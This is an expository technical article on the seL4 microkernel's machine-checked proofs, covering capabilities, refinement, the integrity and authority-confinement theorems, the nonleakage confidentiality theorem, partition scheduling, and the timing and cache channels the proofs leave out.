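# Verified isolation in the seL4 microkernel and the timing channels its proofs exclude

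## seL4, its partitions and the ways information can leak

seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. It was the first general-purpose kernel to come with a proof, checked step by step by a computer, that its code behaves as its specification prescribes. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unrestricted access to memory and devices. All other programs run in user mode and can reach only what the kernel lets them reach. Later proofs about seL4 concern security: in a correct set-up, the kernel keeps one program from changing or reading another's data where a policy forbids it. Those proofs deal with data that sits somewhere in memory or in a register. They leave out what a program can work out from how long things take, and researchers have spent years on that gap since.

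The small size matters because a bug in code that runs in privileged mode can compromise the whole machine. Linux runs its file systems, network protocols and device drivers in that mode, about 20 million lines in all, and Heiser (2020) estimates in *The seL4 Microkernel* that they contain tens of thousands of bugs. A microkernel keeps only the mechanisms that need the privilege. File systems and drivers run as ordinary programs, so a fault in one of them no longer compromises the whole machine.

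seL4 belongs to the L4 family of microkernels, which goes back to the mid-1990s. Its authors worked at NICTA, a government-backed Australian research centre, and at the University of New South Wales, and they had built kernels for industry before; one of theirs shipped on billions of Qualcomm modem chips. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they closed the last gap in the correctness proof on 29 July 2009. The code and proofs became open source five years later to the day.

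### Capabilities and untyped memory

seL4 offers programs a few things: threads; address spaces, which determine what physical memory a thread can access; messages and notifications, by which threads communicate; and interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need attention. The kernel keeps a record, called a kernel object, in its own memory for each thread, address space or communication point. Programs never access these objects directly. To use one, a program needs a capability, which is an unforgeable token that names one object and the rights over it. The kernel holds this token on the program's behalf. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), give the example of a thread that tries to stop another thread or read its registers. No system call will let it do so without a capability for the other thread's object. Programs refer to their capabilities by address, and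 the kernel rejects any address that holds no capability, so a program cannot gain a capability by inventing an address.

Messages and notifications differ in a way that matters for secrecy. A thread that sends a message waits until the receiver takes it, so the sender can infer something about the receiver from the wait. A notification is a one-way signal that never holds up its sender. (The older seL4 papers speak of "asynchronous endpoints".)

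In seL4, programs supply the memory the kernel needs for its records, such as the record of a new thread. An ordinary kernel draws this memory from a pool shared by all programs, so each program can detect when the others have drained it. seL4 has no such pool and instead represents free memory as untyped objects, which are also accessed through capabilities. To create a thread, a program must give the kernel some of its own untyped memory to hold the record, an operation called retyping. The kernel checks that the new object fits inside the untyped region and overlaps nothing else there, then returns a capability for it. Another call, revoke, deletes every capability that descends from a given piece of untyped memory, which removes any subsystem built in that memory and frees the whole piece at once.

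Each kernel record lies in memory that some program supplied, so the kernel's own data divides among programs as cleanly as user memory does. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, call this arrangement essential to the security proofs. The top-level state that belongs to no program consists of only five arrays, two integers and four pointers, which serve scheduling, interrupts and a few other jobs.

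### How a system gets its partitions

seL4 contains mechanisms and no policy. When the machine starts, the kernel passes control to a single initial thread that has capabilities for everything. This thread is an ordinary user program, and its job is to divide up the machine. It creates the partitions, where a partition is a set of programs and kernel objects that the system isolates as a unit. Each one gets threads, page tables, storage for capabilities and perhaps some untyped memory, so that it can go on creating objects of its own. A partition can be large enough to hold a whole Linux system. The initial thread also sets up whatever communication the partitions may have, and then it destroys itself. From that moment no program has authority over the whole machine, and the confidentiality theorem applies from there on.

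Murray and colleagues use a small example with two partitions that take turns on the processor under a fixed schedule. Partition 1 owns a page of memory that Partition 2 may read, and Partition 1 may also send a notification to an object in Partition 2. Partition 1 can therefore write data into the page and signal that the data is ready, but Partition 2 has no right to answer. Information should flow only from Partition 1 to Partition 2.

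All of this depends on the initial thread setting up the system correctly. If it leaves one stray capability behind, the kernel will enforce the wrong arrangement. The developers therefore describe the intended arrangement in a formal language, capDL, listing every object and capability, and a generic start-up program builds the system from that list. By 2014 they had proved that a model of this program either reaches a state matching the description or halts the machine, but not that the program's C code follows the model. In the 2025 revision of his introduction, Heiser still lists the proofs about capDL as incomplete.

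### Channels

The question of what can leak out of a partition is older than seL4. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. Even if the system stops the service from reading anything it should not, the service might still pass the customer's data to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem and described several ways the data could leak. The service can simply write a file in its owner's directory or send the owner a message. Less obviously, it can encode the data in the bill.

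Two of the routes are subtler. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service can therefore signal ones and zeros by opening and closing a file that another program keeps trying to open for writing, and it needs no right to write anything itself. The service can also vary how much it computes and how often it goes to disk, which changes the speed at which other programs run, and one of those programs can measure the change. Noise lowers the rate of this signal but doesn't block it because, as Lampson pointed out, information theory supplies codes that get a message through reliably however small the effect, provided it isn't zero.

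Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels like the last one, which nobody intended for communication, and put the file locks under storage. A storage channel now means a leak through stored state that the receiver can read without measuring time, like the file locks. A timing channel is a leak through how long something takes, like the load. Either can be a covert channel, in which the sender cooperates, such as a malicious program inside a partition trying to leak a secret it has obtained. In a side channel, the sender is a victim, such as an encryption routine whose memory accesses depend on the key.

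The hardware effect may be the same whether a program leaks information deliberately or by accident. But a defence that holds against a cooperating sender also holds against an accidental one, since a victim can at worst do by accident what a malicious program does on purpose. The reverse is not true. Murray and colleagues take the harder case and assume that, after set-up, all user code is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows the code and configuration of the entire system. They limit their claim to storage channels and what an attacker can deduce from the order of events, and exclude timing channels.

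The most important timing channels on seL4 run through the processor's caches. A cache is a small, fast memory next to the processor that keeps copies of recently used data, so the processor can access that data again in a few cycles instead of the hundred or more that main memory takes. Programs that take turns on one processor share its cache, so a program that finds its own data slow to load can infer that another program's accesses have pushed it out. Although the cache physically stores this information, it counts as a timing channel because no instruction reads out the cache's contents, so the receiver needs some kind of clock.

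Lampson thought that designers could block storage channels with fairly simple techniques once they had found every channel. He doubted that a rigorous method for finding them would ever exist, except perhaps for very simple systems. The seL4 confidentiality proof comes close to such a method, but only for a single small kernel and the kinds of state that its models contain.

### Refinement and the 2009 proof

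A machine-checked proof is detailed enough for a program to check each step against the rules of a logic. The seL4 proofs use Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover. People supply the ideas and guide the argument, and Isabelle accepts only steps that follow logically. A proof covers every input and every order of events that the model allows, not just the cases that someone tested.

What the code has to match is the abstract specification, a formal description of what each kernel operation does that leaves out how. Scheduling shows the difference. In the 2009 version of the specification, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. The C code searches a set of priority queues and picks a particular one. The code is more definite than the specification, and that is allowed. The relation between them is refinement. For a system A, a starting state s and a sequence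 of steps t, let execution(A, s, t) be the set of observable states that A can reach from s by performing t. Then a concrete system C refines A when

execution(C, s, t) ⊆ execution(A, s, t), for every s and every t.

Each execution of the concrete system is also an execution of the abstract one. There are infinitely many executions, so the proof works on single steps. It defines a relation between concrete and abstract states, then shows that for every step the concrete system can take from a related pair of states, the abstract system has a step that leads to another related pair. By induction, the two systems remain related throughout every execution. The model represents user programs as arbitrary changes to the memory they can access, so the result holds for malicious programs too.

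In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved this for 8,700 lines of C, using 200,000 lines of proof script. Their proof used an intermediate specification that already has the data structures of the final code. Much of the work was proving invariants, facts that every kernel operation must preserve. They needed more than 150, including that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, loops forever or suffers a buffer overflow, provided the assumptions about the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware hold. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification exposed another 144.

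By the seL4 team's 2009 count, the proof took about 20 person-years, 9 on tools and 11 on seL4 itself, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Murray and colleagues later put the proof at around 25 person-years, and the 2014 account lists 22.7 for the proof and kernel together. On any of these counts, proving the kernel correct took roughly ten times as much work as building it.

That work also made the security proofs easier. If every execution of the C code is an execution of the specification, then any property that holds for all executions of the specification also holds for the code, so it can be proved on the specification, which is shorter and simpler. Klein and colleagues estimated in 2014 that this reduced the effort for the security proofs by at least a factor of ten.

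An implementation can refine its specification and still leak secrets. Suppose the specification lets the kernel set a variable to either 0 or 1. An implementation that chooses the value according to another partition's secret refines that specification but leaks the secret. For a confidentiality proof to carry over to the code, the seL4 team had to remove such free choices from the specification wherever a partition could see the outcome.

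With that done, the claims about a running system form a chain. From the top down:

1. The initial program has set up the partitions in accordance with a policy.
2. Given such a set-up, the abstract specification has the security property in question, integrity or confidentiality.
3. The C code refines the abstract specification.
4. The binary that the compiler produced refines the C code.

The chain of proofs assumes that the hardware works correctly. Each processor architecture and each major configuration of the kernel also needs its own chain. The early results were for 32-bit Arm. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation reported that the company Proofcraft had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, the last of the security proofs for that architecture, and had proved functional correctness on RISC-V for the configuration with new real-time scheduling.

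No part of the proof chain describes execution time. The specification defines what a system call does but not how long it takes, so a kernel that ran a millisecond longer whenever some secret bit was 1 would still refine it. The models also omit the contents of caches. Researchers have to add some representation of time and the hardware's hidden state to the models before they can state a property about timing channels, let alone prove it.

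## The integrity proof: a limit on what a program can change

The 2009 proof showed that seL4's code follows its specification, but not that the specification is secure. If the specification let one program overwrite another's memory, code that followed it would too. Klein, Murray and colleagues reported in *Provable Security* (2011) that the seL4 team found two such holes by reading through the specification. A program with a read-only capability for a thread could turn it into a read-write one, and another supposedly read-only capability let its holder change state. Both rights dated from an early idea of how people would build systems on the kernel, and nobody had paid them much attention since. The team removed them from the interface, and repairing the correctness proof took less than a person-week.

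In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Sewell, Winwood and colleagues then proved two security properties of the specification. Integrity means that a running program changes only what the policy lets it change. Authority confinement means that no program's rights grow beyond what the policy allows. Without authority confinement, integrity would protect little, since a program that can't write to a page now might gain the right to do so later.

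### The policy as a graph

A system call can change objects for which the calling program holds no capability, so integrity can't be stated as a rule that a program may change an object only if it holds a capability for it. When a thread sends a message, the kernel changes the endpoint (the object through which messages pass), the states of the sending and receiving threads, and the memory that holds the receiver's incoming message. The sender needs a capability only for the endpoint, and the receiver is whichever thread is waiting there. A rule based on individual capabilities would also be unwieldy, because a large system can contain hundreds of thousands of them.

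Sewell and colleagues therefore check each change against a simpler picture of the system, the access-control policy. The policy consists of a graph G, an abstraction function f and the name of the currently running subject. The nodes of the graph are subjects, and an edge (a, r, b) gives subject a the right r over subject b. The system's designer chooses f, which assigns every kernel object and memory address to one subject. A subject typically covers a few threads and everything private to them, which can amount to thousands of objects.

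The rules in NICTA's *Access* (2014), the proof file that defines integrity, give the edges roughly these meanings:

| Edge from a to b | What a can do while it runs |
|---|---|
| Read | read b's memory, but change nothing |
| Write | change the contents of b's memory |
| Notify | change b's notifications and wake threads that wait on them |
| SyncSend | change b's endpoints and deliver messages to threads that wait there |
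| Receive | take signals and messages from b's notifications and endpoints, and release waiting senders |
| Reset | reset b's notifications and endpoints, which interrupts any thread waiting there |
| Grant | send capabilities along with messages through b's endpoints |
| Control | practically anything |

The 2011 paper has a single Send label and calls Control "Everything". *Types* (2021), by Data61, the research group at Australia's national science agency that took over the work, adds labels for calls, replies and the deletion of derived capabilities.

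Control is a deliberately coarse category. A capability for a thread, a page table, a store of capabilities or a piece of untyped memory counts as Control over its target, even if the holder never uses most of the power it gives. Sewell and colleagues could use such a coarse category because mutually distrusting programs rarely need to share these objects. They share memory pages, endpoints and notifications, where one side can have the right to send or write and the other only to receive or read.

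### When a state fits the policy

The policy has to be true of the running system. Let auth(s) be the set of all rights in a kernel state s, where (x, r, y) means that object x has right r over object y. Replace each object by its subject, and the result must lie inside the graph:

{ (f(x), r, f(y)) : (x, r, y) ∈ auth(s) } ⊆ G.

Most, but not all, of auth(s) comes from capabilities. A thread waiting to complete a send counts as having the right to send, because the kernel checks the capability only when the send begins. Page tables also count, since they give access to the memory they map. The graph over-approximates the real rights and may contain edges that correspond to nothing in the current state, so it can stay fixed while programs create, copy and delete capabilities.

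The graph must also be well-formed for the current subject c, which comes down to four conditions:

- c has every right over itself.
- c has no Control over any other subject.
- If a has Grant over an endpoint and b has Receive over it, then a and b have Control over each other.
- c may send a signal wherever a device interrupt may send one. Interrupts can arrive during anyone's turn, and the proof attributes whatever happens in that turn to c.

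Write refined(p, s) when the state s fits the policy p and p is well-formed.

Together, the condition on Grant and the ban on Control require threads that pass capabilities to one another to belong to the same subject. If c could grant capabilities to another subject, the two would need Control over each other, which c may not have. Without this restriction, a subject with Grant could send another subject a capability to write to one of the sender's pages, and the system would then contain a right that the graph lacks.

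Sewell and colleagues also had subtler reasons. A sender can later revoke a capability it has passed on, so each transfer gives the sender some power over the receiver's capability storage. And if a sender is already waiting when the receiver makes its call, the receiver is the current subject when the capability arrives, so it appears to have created a new right. They thought a more complicated rule could allow some of these transfers safely, but they had not yet needed one.

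### The two theorems

Write s → s′ for a kernel call that starts in state s, ends in state s′ and comes from a thread of the current subject. Then, for every policy p:

- Authority confinement: if refined(p, s) and s → s′, then refined(p, s′).
- Integrity: if refined(p, s) and s → s′, then integrity(p, s, s′).

Here integrity(p, s, s′) means that every difference between s and s′ is a change the policy permits the current subject to make. Both theorems also require the kernel's invariants to hold in s, which the 2009 proof had already established.

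Each theorem covers a single kernel call. To cover a sequence, start in a state s₀ that fits the policy. Integrity limits how s₁ can differ from s₀, and authority confinement guarantees that s₁ fits the same policy. Both theorems therefore apply again to the call that leads from s₁ to s₂, and so on for as long as the system runs. What remains is to join the individual limits into one, and for that Sewell and colleagues proved that integrity is transitive:

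integrity(p, s₀, s₁) and integrity(p, s₁, s₂) imply integrity(p, s₀, s₂).

Programs also write to memory directly, without calling the kernel. A lemma in NICTA's *ADT_AC* (2014) shows that such a write can change only memory over which the subject has Write authority.

A gap remains when the processor switches from one subject to another, because the policy specifies the current subject and must also be well-formed for the new one. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, points out that this gap disappears in a static system, where no subject has Control over any other. The graph is then well-formed whichever subject is running, so if the initial state fits the policy, every later state does too.

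### An example with two subjects

Take the two partitions from the previous section, with one subject for each. S1 may send notifications to S2, and S2 may read a page that belongs to S1. The proof repository contains a version of this system in Proofcraft's *Example_Valid_State* (2023), where S1 goes by the name Low and S2 by the name High. The abstraction function assigns the shared page to S1 and the notification to S2. Apart from the rights that each subject has over itself, the graph has three edges:

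(S1, Notify, S2), (S1, Reset, S2), (S2, Read, S1).

The Reset edge is there because every capability for a notification carries that right, even one meant only for sending.

While S1 runs, it may change anything of its own, including the shared page. In S2, it may change the notification and wake a thread that is waiting on that notification. Waking the thread means marking it as running, changing its registers, possibly filling its message buffer, and putting it in the queue for the processor. The Reset edge also lets S1 make a waiting thread restart its call. S1 can't change the rest of S2's memory, S2's page tables or S2's stored capabilities.

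That limit is looser than it needs to be. S1 has a capability for only one notification, but the graph records a Notify edge to S2 as a whole. If S2 had ten notifications, the theorem would not rule out S1 changing all ten and disturbing the threads waiting on any of them. A designer who wants a tighter limit can make the shared notification a separate subject, with a Notify edge from S1 and a Receive edge from S2. The comments in NICTA's file recommend this arrangement for endpoints between programs that don't trust each other.

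S2 may change only what belongs to S2, since Read permits no changes. Suppose that a thread of S2 makes any system call, with any arguments, in a state s that fits the policy. The policy doesn't allow the call to change an object that belongs to S1, because S2 doesn't own the object and has no edge to S1 that would permit a change.

The remaining possibility is that a thread of S1 is waiting on one of S2's endpoints or notifications. S2 has every right over these, so it could legitimately wake the thread and change its state. But a waiting thread counts as having a right over the endpoint or notification it is waiting on. The state s would then contain a SyncSend or Receive right from S1 to S2, and the graph has no such edge. So no thread of S1 is waiting there, and the object must be the same in s′ as in s.

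This reasoning needs one small qualification. If the call ends with the scheduler choosing a thread of S1 that was due to restart, the kernel marks that thread as running and sets the address at which it resumes. The rules permit this whichever subject was running before.

Authority confinement keeps this limit in place for later calls. S2 can copy its read-only capability for the page any number of times, or create new threads from its own untyped memory, but it can never gain the right to write to the page. Proofcraft's file includes a checked lemma that S2 can affect no subject except itself.

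### From the specification to the C code

Sewell and colleagues proved integrity for the abstract specification, and refinement transfers the result to the C code. The transfer is direct for the memory of user programs, where "unchanged" means that the bytes are the same. "Unchanged" has a slightly weaker meaning for the kernel's own records.

The kernel tracks which capabilities descend from which others. In the specification, this is a map from each capability to its parent, and a program that rearranges its own capabilities changes only its own entries. The C code stores the same tree as a linked list, so the same operation may update pointers stored next to another subject's capabilities. Such an update changes bytes in that subject's kernel records but not the information they represent. Sewell and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter to someone who relies on integrity to reason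 about programs, since that person works with the specification's view of the kernel.

The proof took about 10 person-months over four months and came to 10,500 lines of Isabelle. Klein and colleagues reported 7.4 person-months in their 2014 account. Both figures are low because the team could build on the correctness proof.

The fixed graph also made the proof easier. The team had twice tried to show that seL4 follows the take-grant model, a classic account of how capabilities spread. Those attempts stalled because one seL4 call corresponds to several take-grant steps, and capabilities can move or disappear between those steps. The new proof went smoothly by comparison, uncovered no further violations and required no change to the kernel.

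### Limiting programs that nobody has verified

The integrity theorem is useful for proving properties of a whole system. Such a proof repeatedly relies on framing rules, which state what stays the same while another program runs. Ordinarily, one would have to study that program's code to derive these rules. With the integrity theorem, the policy is enough, because the theorem holds for any code the program might contain.

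Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects a user's terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. No information may pass between the networks. A complete Linux system does the routing, and its millions of lines of code are impractical to verify. But the policy gives Linux access to only one of the networks, and the theorem limits what it can change even if an attacker takes full control of it. When the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager destroys the Linux system and starts a fresh one with access to the other network.

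The theorem doesn't apply when the router manager runs, because the router manager needs power over the Linux system and access to both networks, and a policy that allows this isn't well-formed. The theorem covers the steps of the untrusted programs, and a separate proof has to cover the router manager's step. That proof must also show that the new arrangement fits a new policy, so that the theorem applies again. This approach works well if the trusted part is small. In the team's design, the trusted part was less than 1,500 lines, excluding the kernel, compared with a million or more lines of untrusted code. In 2011, the proof about the router manager's code was still future work, as was a proof that the device starts up in the right configuration.

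### What integrity leaves out

The theorem limits what a program can write, but not what information it can obtain. For example, a faulty kernel could have a system call that copies an encryption key from S1's private memory into S2's. When S2 makes the call, S1 stays the same, no capability moves, and the only changes are within S2, which S2 is allowed to modify. Both theorems would hold for this kernel even though S2 would have the key.

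Adding more rules about permitted changes wouldn't fix this. Klein and colleagues explain that comparing the states before and after a call can show that S2's memory changed, but not what information S2 gained from the change. Determining that requires checking whether S2's memory would have ended up different if S1's key had been different.

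## The confidentiality theorem: what it says

Confidentiality is a property of pairs of runs. Suppose one partition holds an encryption key that another must not learn, and the system runs twice with different keys but everything else the same. If the second partition always ends up with the same contents in both runs, its programs have learned nothing about the key, whatever they tried. Murray and colleagues proved in 2013 that seL4 has this property for runs of any length, wherever the policy forbids information flow.

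The threat model covers a physically secured machine with a single processor core and trusted hardware, which may be connected to untrusted networks. As before, all programs work together to violate the policy after set-up, and they may execute any instructions and attempt any kernel call. The attacker knows everything except the contents of the other partitions, and succeeds by reading or inferring contents that the policy keeps secret.

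### From rights to permitted flows

The access-control policy used in the integrity proof lists rights such as Read and Notify. For confidentiality, the team used those rights to compute a policy that specifies who may learn about whom. Each subject Si has a corresponding partition Pi. Another partition, PSched, represents the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides who runs next.

The first step is to find each partition's extent, the set of subjects it can learn about directly. The extent of Pi includes Si itself, any subject that Si may read, and any subject whose state the kernel reads during one of Si's system calls and then reveals through the call's results or effects.

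Write Pi ⇝ Pj if information may flow from Pi to Pj. Two rules determine these flows:

1. Pi ⇝ Pj if the access-control policy lets Si affect any subject in the extent of Pj.
2. PSched ⇝ every partition, including itself.

"Affect" comes from the integrity theorem. Si can affect a subject if integrity permits some change to that subject's objects while Si runs.

In the running example, S1 may send notifications to S2, and S2 may read a page that belongs to S1. The extent of P1 is {S1}, and the extent of P2 is {S1, S2}. P1 ⇝ P2 holds for two separate reasons. S1 can affect S2 by sending a notification, and S1 can change its own memory, which is in P2's extent. Information may not flow from P2 to P1, because S2 would have to affect S1, and a Read right does not let S2 change the page.

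The extent of P2 contains all of S1, although S2 has access to only one of S1's pages. The theorem therefore doesn't limit what P2 can learn about the rest of S1. In this system, even the confidentiality theorem would allow the faulty kernel call that copies S1's private key into S2's memory, since the policy lets any information in S1 flow to P2. The theorem would rule out a call that copied a key from S2 to S1. A designer who wants to protect the rest of S1 could make the shared page a separate subject, much like the one for a shared notification.

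If two partitions share a message endpoint, the rules allow information to flow in both directions, so a one-way link has to use notifications or shared memory.

Neither rule lets an ordinary partition send information to PSched. The scheduler affects every partition, so if an ordinary partition could influence scheduling decisions, it could use them to signal to any other partition.

### A schedule that no partition can influence

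seL4's original scheduler doesn't isolate programs in this way. It runs threads by priority, so a low-priority thread can tell whether a high-priority thread has used its time. Gerwin Klein, one of the proof's authors, explained the consequence on the seL4 mailing list in reply to a question from Tate-Gans (2022): the high-priority thread can signal to the other one even if they share no endpoint, notification or memory.

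The team therefore added a scheduler for partitions. The partitions take turns in a fixed round-robin order, each for a fixed number of timer ticks. Within a turn, the kernel still picks among the partition's threads by priority. If none of them is ready, the processor idles until the turn ends. This wastes processor time, but letting another partition use it would reveal that the first had nothing to do.

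The schedule alone now determines which partition runs, and only that partition's state affects which of its threads runs. Threads in the same partition get no such protection from each other, so the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* limits the confidentiality guarantee to separate partitions.

The scheduler also complicates the definition of confidentiality. Older definitions assume that each action belongs to a known partition. But a system call doesn't identify its caller, so the kernel has to look up which thread is running. In *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (2012), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues therefore made the acting partition depend on the state. Here part(s) denotes the partition running in state s. With this change, the definition also covers leaks through the scheduler's decisions, for instance if the scheduler ran a thread in one partition only when a thread in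 another had nothing to do.

### From one tick to the next

The definition compares states after a certain number of steps, so the team had to decide what counts as a step. A single system call doesn't work as the step, although it would be the natural choice.

The reason is how the model represents interrupts. The model has no clock, only an endless stream of entries, each recording whether an interrupt occurred. A counter tracks the current position in the stream and advances whenever the kernel checks for an interrupt. The proof treats this position as public, so it serves as a crude measure of global time. Some long system calls, such as revoke, pause to check for interrupts. The number of checks depends on the call's data, so revoking memory with many descendants can advance the counter further than revoking memory with few. If each system call were a single step, the public counter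 could depend on private data afterwards.

In reality, no other partition can see the counter until it gets a turn. The team therefore merged everything a partition does between one timer tick and the next into a single step. In the configurations the theorem covers, only the timer may interrupt the processor. The partition's step always ends with the counter at the next timer interrupt, however many checks the partition causes. The scheduler then takes a separate step, in which it handles the tick, switches partitions if the turn is over, and advances the counter by one.

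### Nonleakage

In the theorem, states s and t have "the same contents" for an ordinary partition P, written same(P, s, t), if every object and memory location in P's extent is identical in both. For the scheduler, same(PSched, s, t) means that s and t agree on the scheduler's private state, which includes the running partition, the number of ticks left in its turn and the position in the interrupt stream.

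The theorem also has to take indirect flows into account. Let sources(n, s, P) be the set of partitions that may influence P over the n steps that follow state s. With no steps to come, only P itself counts:

sources(0, s, P) = {P}.

For n + 1 steps, consider every state s′ that the system can reach from s in one step. Then sources(n + 1, s, P) consists of:

- every partition that is in sources(n, s′, P) for all such s′;
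- part(s), if for each such s′ there is a partition Q in sources(n, s′, P) with part(s) ⇝ Q.

So the running partition joins the set if it may send information to a partition that can still pass that information on to P in the remaining steps. The 2012 paper used a broader definition, in which one suitable s′ was enough. Murray and colleagues showed that both versions lead to the same security property.

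Suppose there are three partitions, where P1 may send notifications to P2, P2 may send notifications to P3, and there are no other links. Then P1 ⇝ P2 and P2 ⇝ P3, but P1 may not send information directly to P3. To find out who can influence P3 over two steps, work backwards from the end. (The scheduler's steps in between add only PSched, so the table leaves them out.)

| | P1 runs, then P2 | P2 runs, then P1 |
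|---|---|---|
| No steps left | {P3} | {P3} |
| Include the second step | {P2, P3}, because P2 ⇝ P3 | {P3}, because P1 may not send to P3 |
| Include the first step | {P1, P2, P3}, because P1 ⇝ P2 | {P2, P3}, because P2 ⇝ P3 |

If P1 runs first, it can signal to P2, which can then signal to P3. If P2 runs first, its turn is over when P1 sends its signal, so P1 can't influence P3 until P2 runs again. Under a round-robin schedule, the lasting guarantee is that information from P1 can reach P3 only if P2 runs in between.

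This kind of policy is useful if P2 is a filter or an encryption program between a secret and a network. But the theorem doesn't limit what P2 passes on, so a malicious P2 could forward everything it receives. If security depends on P2 holding something back, someone has to verify P2 separately.

The example also depends on using notifications. If P3 instead read a page belonging to S2, P3's extent would include all of S2. Since S1 can affect S2, rule 1 would then give P1 ⇝ P3, and the policy would no longer require information from P1 to pass through P2.

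Nonleakage, the property that Murray and colleagues proved, is the following. For every number of steps n, every partition P and all reachable states s and t:

if same(PSched, s, t), and same(Q, s, t) for every Q in sources(n, s, P),
then same(P, s′, t′) for all states s′ and t′ that the system can reach in n steps from s and t respectively.

In the system with two partitions, P2 is never a source for P1. Suppose two states agree on the scheduler and on everything in S1, but S2 holds different secrets in each. After any number of steps, the contents of P1 are the same in both runs. P1's programs can work only with those contents, so they cannot tell which secrets S2 holds.

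The theorem applies if the state at the end of set-up satisfies the kernel's invariants and fits an access-control policy that is well-formed for every subject. It also restricts interrupts and cross-partition capabilities. The team proved nonleakage for the abstract specification and used refinement to extend the result to the 8,830 lines of C.

A system that got stuck partway through a step would satisfy the definition trivially, since there would be no later states to compare. The team ruled this out using the correctness proof, which shows that every kernel operation finishes. They also had to assume that timer interrupts keep arriving forever, so that each partition's step ends.

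### How nonleakage differs from noninterference

Von Oheimb introduced nonleakage in *Information Flow Control Revisited* (2004) for systems that must protect the secrets they already contain but don't need to hide that a secret event has occurred. One such system was the Infineon SLE66, a smart-card processor that couldn't avoid revealing whether certain secret functions were available but could still protect their code.

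Classical noninterference is about hiding actions. It compares two runs from the same state, one with a full sequence of actions and one without any action that isn't allowed to influence the observer, directly or indirectly. The system satisfies noninterference if the observer can't tell the two runs apart. Nonleakage instead compares runs of the same sequence from two different states.

Noninterference and nonleakage are easy to confuse because people often use "noninterference" for both. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* (2020), Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues examined the specifications of 11 verified systems and found four kinds under that name. They classified seL4's as nonleakage. They recommend noninterference if an attacker must not find out, say, whether another process has allocated memory, and nonleakage if only the contents of that memory are secret.

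Nelson and colleagues also point out that nonleakage requires defining which states look the same to each partition, and that this definition can be hard to write and check. In seL4, the definition depends on the extents. An extent that is too large makes the theorem weaker but not false, as happens with S1's private memory in the two-partition example.

#### Can a partition learn that others have acted?

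One objection to nonleakage is that it lets a partition learn that others have acted. If the scheduler kept a count in P1's memory of the steps P2 had taken, nonleakage would allow it, because the count would be the same in both runs whatever secrets P2 held. Noninterference would forbid it, because leaving out P2's steps would change the count.

Murray and colleagues reply that the fixed schedule already makes this number public. Anyone who knows the schedule and how many ticks have passed can work out how many steps P2 has taken. Leaving out some of those steps would produce a run that can't happen under the schedule, so the comparison noninterference relies on makes little sense here.

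The tally also reveals very little, because P2 takes one step per tick whether it computes, makes system calls or does nothing. What P2 did is part of its contents, which nonleakage protects. In the mailing-list reply, Klein gave the example that a thread in one partition can't observe whether a thread in another has yielded the processor.

The proof goes somewhat beyond nonleakage. In 2012, the team had identified an extra condition that would also hide other partitions' actions: if the running partition may not send information to P, its step must leave P's contents unchanged. The 2013 proof uses the integrity theorem to establish this for every P except PSched, so P2's steps can't change P1's contents. PSched is an exception because the scheduler's position in the interrupt stream advances whenever any partition runs, and the scheduler may pass that information to every partition.

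All of this depends on a fixed schedule. Developers used to compile the schedule into the kernel, but *Runtime Domain Schedules* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, 2025) proposed letting a program set up several schedules and switch between them while the system runs. An aircraft, for example, could have one schedule for "wheels up" and another for "wheels down". The program needs a particular capability to do this. The feature arrived on 31 March 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026).

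If a program changes the schedule in response to something it has learned, it sends information to the scheduler, which the flow rules forbid. Other partitions could detect the change from the number of ticks between their turns. The number of steps would no longer be public in advance, so the reply to the objection would fail. Klein and colleagues therefore say that the confidentiality proof carries over only if the capability no longer exists or nobody uses it. A system can still set its schedule at start-up, delete the capability and keep the guarantee. They rejected moving partition scheduling out of the kernel, because isolation would then no longer be a property of seL4.

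The reply also covers only the number of steps, not how long they take. If P2 makes a long system call just before its turn ends, the kernel may have to finish the call before it can switch partitions. P1 then starts late and can measure the delay with a precise enough clock. The number of steps in the model is the same either way. Klein's mailing-list reply lists these delays, along with caches and branch predictors, among the timing effects that the partition scheduler doesn't fully hide.

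Even within the model, every partition may know:

- the schedule, and therefore which other partitions exist, when they run and for how long;
- the global time, as given by the position in the interrupt stream;
- when its own turn starts, that the previous partition's turn has run out.

The theorem therefore doesn't help if a partition's existence has to stay secret. Murray and colleagues also mention that a stronger kind of separation could hide the passage of time from some partitions, but their proof doesn't establish it.

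## How the confidentiality theorem is proved, one step at a time

The seL4 team proved nonleakage by proving an unwinding condition, which is a condition on single steps that implies it. This is a standard way to prove properties of this kind. Nonleakage covers runs of every length from every suitable pair of states, so nobody could prove it by checking each run.

Like a refinement proof, the confidentiality proof compares two executions and shows that every step preserves a relation between them. A refinement proof compares an execution of the code with one of the specification, whereas the confidentiality proof compares two executions of the same system that start from states differing in some partition's secrets.

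### The condition

The team named its condition confidentiality-u. For every partition P and all reachable states s and t:

if same(P, s, t) and same(PSched, s, t),
and if, whenever part(s) ⇝ P, also same(part(s), s, t),
then same(P, s′, t′) for all states s′ and t′ that the system can reach in one step from s and t respectively.

P's contents after a step can depend only on the earlier contents of P, of the scheduler, and of the running partition if the policy lets it send information to P. This condition does not involve the number of steps or the set of sources.

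In the two-partition system, for example, a single step of P2 must leave P1 with the same contents whichever secrets S2 holds.

### From one step to many

In 2012, Murray and colleagues proved by induction on the number of steps that the condition implies nonleakage. The proof must show that if two states s and t agree on the scheduler and on every partition in sources(n + 1, s, P), then after one step the new states s′ and t′ agree on the scheduler and on every partition in sources(n, s′, P). The induction hypothesis then covers the remaining n steps.

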